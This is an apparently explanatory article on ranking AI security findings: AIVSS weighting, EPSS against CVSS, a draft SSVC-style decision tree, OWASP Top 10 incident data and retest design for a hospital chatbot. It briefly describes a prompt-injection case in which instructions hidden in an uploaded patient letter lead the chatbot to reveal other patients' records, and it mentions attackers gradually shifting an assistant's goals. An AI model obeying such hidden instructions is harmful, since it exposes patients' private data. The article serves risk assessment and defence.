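Blast radius is how far the damage could spread. The first three ratings run from 1 to 5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. The weights add up to 1, and users can choose them to suit their deployment.

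Here is how the formula treats two invented findings, with equal weights and with the weights that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments (0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20):

| Finding | Severity | Blast radius | Reproducibility | Confidence | Equal weights | Experiment's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and wide-reaching, but rarely reproduced | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Minor and certain | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

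With equal weights, the minor finding ranks first. The experiment's weights reverse the order, so this example doesn't show that the system as tested favours trivial findings. But a user who chose equal weights because they seemed neutral would get a quite different list of repairs.

The experiments used cut-offs of 4.2, 3.2 and 2.0 to sort findings into four priority classes. With the experiments' weights, both findings fall in the second class. With equal weights, the severe finding drops to the third class while the minor one stays in the second.

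The score adds the judge's confidence in a finding to ratings that describe the failure itself. As a result, a minor finding gains points when the judge is certain of it, and a dubious one loses very little. With the experiment's weights, a finding with the maximum for every other rating scores 5.0 at full confidence and 4.1 at a confidence of 0.1. If confidence is the probability that the failure is real, the second finding is probably a false alarm, but it scores only 0.1 below the top priority class.

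Multiplying seems more logical, since a 30% chance that a failure is real should count for 30% of its expected harm, but on these rating scales it would push the severe finding even further down. That finding's other three ratings average 3.7, which becomes 1.1 after multiplying by 0.3, while the minor finding stays at 3.0. This happens because the scale treats the worst severity as only two and a half times as bad as a minor one.

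Using real quantities can give a very different result. Suppose the severe failure would cost $1 million each time and the minor one $2,000, and that the severe one happens a hundredth as often. For each $2,000 minor failure, the severe one then adds an expected loss of $1 million × 0.01 × 0.3, or $3,000, where the 0.3 accounts for doubt about the severe finding. The severe finding therefore ranks first.

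Confidence also helps decide what to do next. If a severe finding has a confidence of 0.3, someone should read the transcript and repeat the test before anybody pays for a repair. This might take an afternoon, and it could remove a false alarm from the list or move a real danger to the top. If the scores are combined into a single sum, readers can't tell which findings need a repair and which need to be checked first.

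### What software security can test

Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) notes that simple linear scores can beat intuition if somebody checks their predictions against what happens. Such checks are possible in software security because organisations have recorded for years which known flaws attackers target.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days. It updates its estimates daily using a statistical model fitted to past attacks, with inputs such as the type of flaw, the vendor and whether working attack code is public. CVSS instead rates how severe a flaw is.

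FIRST, the international forum of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on about 139,000 flaws, using attacks that sensors recorded in October 2023:

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws it catches | Attacked flaws per 100 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4 |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65 |

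For each flaw fixed, the EPSS rule catches about 16 times as many attacked flaws as the CVSS rule. But it also misses 37% of attacked flaws, compared with 18% for CVSS, so the comparison isn't quite even. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, who develop EPSS, reported in 2023 that when the EPSS cut-off was lowered until both rules caught the same share, EPSS required about an eighth as many fixes as CVSS.

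These results are for version 3 of EPSS. Version 4 replaced it in March 2025, so current figures will differ. The test counts only attacks that sensors detect, and an attempted attack may not succeed. But the predictions came before the attacks, so the results do test forecasting.

CVSS predicts attacks poorly, but it is still useful because it measures severity, which EPSS does not. A flaw with a 20% chance of attack on a machine that displays the canteen menu matters less than one with a 5% chance on the system that stores prescriptions. To rank fixes, a security team needs to know the probability of an attack, the consequences for its own organisation, and the cost of each fix.

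### Replacing the score with a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. The person handling a flaw answers a few questions, and the answers lead to an action. OWASP is working on such a tree to accompany AIVSS. It wants organisations to rank repairs by AIVSS score instead of CVSS score, and to use the tree to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions that fit their situation.

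A draft is available in CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a page from the security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The tree has three questions with three possible answers each:

- Exploitation: is there no known attack, a public method, or an active attack?
- Agentic impact level: is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with considerable autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems or change its own logic?
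- Systemic impact: would the damage be contained, significant or critical?

Of the 27 combinations, one allows the organisation to defer the repair, 7 lead to a scheduled repair, 11 to a repair outside the normal schedule, and 8 to immediate action.

Suppose someone publishes a way to hide instructions in a letter that a patient uploads, which could make a hospital's chatbot reveal many patients' records. The hospital might class the chatbot as a specialist and the impact as critical, since the draft counts a widespread data breach as critical. The tree then calls for a repair outside the normal schedule. Having a nurse approve every action could change the chatbot's class to copilot, but the tree would still call for a repair outside the normal schedule. Limiting the chatbot to the records of the patient in the conversation would reduce the impact to contained, and the repair could then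 wait for the normal schedule.

The decision tree is more helpful than a score of 8.3 because the hospital can see which change makes the problem less urgent. The tree also avoids arithmetic on ordinal ratings. Someone still had to decide the outcome for each combination of ratings, but a reader can dispute any of the 27 decisions without recalculating the others.

The draft tree doesn't use the AIVSS score or severity band as an input, so the two methods can disagree. For example, OWASP's assistant whose goals an attacker gradually changes scores 7.1, or "High". If the attack method is public and the damage is contained, the tree would schedule the repair normally for a copilot but sooner for a prime mover. The assistant could be classed as a prime mover because it can change its own goals. The tree also leaves out the cost and effectiveness of a fix, so it can show how soon to act but not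 which repair to choose.

### What AI lacks for a similar test

The evidence behind the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list of security risks that OWASP (2026) updated in August, may be the closest thing to outcome data in AI security. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the ranking is based 75% on a community vote and 25% on incident records. The records cover 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. ReversingLabs quotes the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson, as saying this was the first time in three years that there was enough data to influence the ranking.

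Prompt injection, smuggling instructions into the text a model reads, came first in the vote. It would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident records alone. OWASP attributes this to years of defensive work that have prevented successful attacks. That may be right, but practitioners could also be overestimating the risk, or the records could be missing attacks that nobody noticed.

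Records of successful attacks aren't enough to rank mitigation work. Incidents become rare when defences work, and a team that cut the defences for that reason could bring the incidents back. The data behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) are better for this purpose because sensors also record failed attempts.

By contrast, wrong answers, the hospital's main worry, rank lower by votes than by incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP considers misinformation one of the top threats by number of incidents, yet it ranks only seventh.

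A proper test of AI risk scores would need several things that software security already has, at least in part. Known software flaws have shared identifiers, so two organisations can tell when they are reporting the same one. Most AI failures have no such identifier, and it isn't clear whether two prompts that produce the same dangerous advice are one flaw or two. Researchers would also need to know how many systems were exposed, which version each ran, and which safeguards were active at the time.

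Testing a ranking of mitigations takes more than testing how well a score predicts harm. Researchers would also need records of what organisations fixed, what each fix cost, and how often the failure happened before and after. Such records are less necessary for software because a patch usually either works or doesn't.

### From a list of scores to a repaired system

Until such data exist, the hospital can still use scores to decide which findings to examine first. Suppose it has 60 findings. The team could start with the 15 highest-scoring ones, along with any others that break a fixed requirement or could cause a death. It should also examine a few of the remaining findings at random to check for serious problems that were scored too low. If 9 of 45 low-scoring findings are serious, a random sample of five has about a 69% chance of including at least one.

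Opening a finding means reading the conversation, trying to reproduce the failure and looking for its cause. If four findings about wrong doses all involve brand names, one repair could resolve them. A high-scoring finding might turn out to be the judge's mistake.

The team then estimates how much each possible repair would reduce risk relative to its cost, including repairs that cover several findings. A low and a high estimate are usually enough. If one repair saves between $20,000 and $40,000 and another of equal cost saves between $5,000 and $15,000, more precise estimates wouldn't change their order. If the ranges overlap a lot, a small trial of both repairs may be more useful than further discussion.

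After a repair, the team has to test again, but the new test can easily make a useless repair look effective. For example, a team might test 20 kinds of question with 100 prompts each, when every kind has a true failure rate of 5%. By chance, the worst kind will on average show a failure rate of about 9%. If the team then makes a change that does nothing and tests that kind again with new prompts, the rate will probably be close to 5%, and the change will seem to have removed nearly half of the failures.

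To avoid this, the team can run the old and new versions on the same fresh prompts. The prompts should come from someone who hasn't seen the repair, because a filter that blocks the exact wording of the original finding may not stop a paraphrase. The retest should also include harmless questions, to check whether the chatbot now refuses too much, and some questions on other risks, in case the repair has made those worse.

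The retest needs enough prompts to support the claim. Suppose a repair is meant to cut wrong doses from 10% of answers to 2.5%. With 200 separate prompts for each version, the team would expect about 20 failures before the repair and 5 after, a difference of 7.5 ± 4.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the repair helps, but the true reduction could be less than a third of the original rate. Even with no failures in 300 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%.

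The last step is to record the residual risk. For leaked records, the hospital might write that the expected loss was $40,000 a year and is now about $5,000, or up to $10,000 if the identity check and the narrower permissions stop the same leaks. The record should include the test date, what the retest left out, and who accepted the remaining risk. OWASP recommends entering AIVSS results in an organisation's general risk register so managers can compare them with other risks. It also recommends reassessing at regular intervals and after any major change to the system or the threats it faces.

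Ranking mitigations by risk reduction per dollar can leave the largest risk untouched for years because nobody has a good way to reduce it. After adding the identity check and narrowing the permissions, the hospital would still expect to lose $100,000 a year from wrong doses. It shouldn't ignore that risk just because the only available fix is poor. The hospital could ask the vendor to develop a better fix, stop the chatbot from answering questions about doses, or decide openly that the chatbot is worth the loss.
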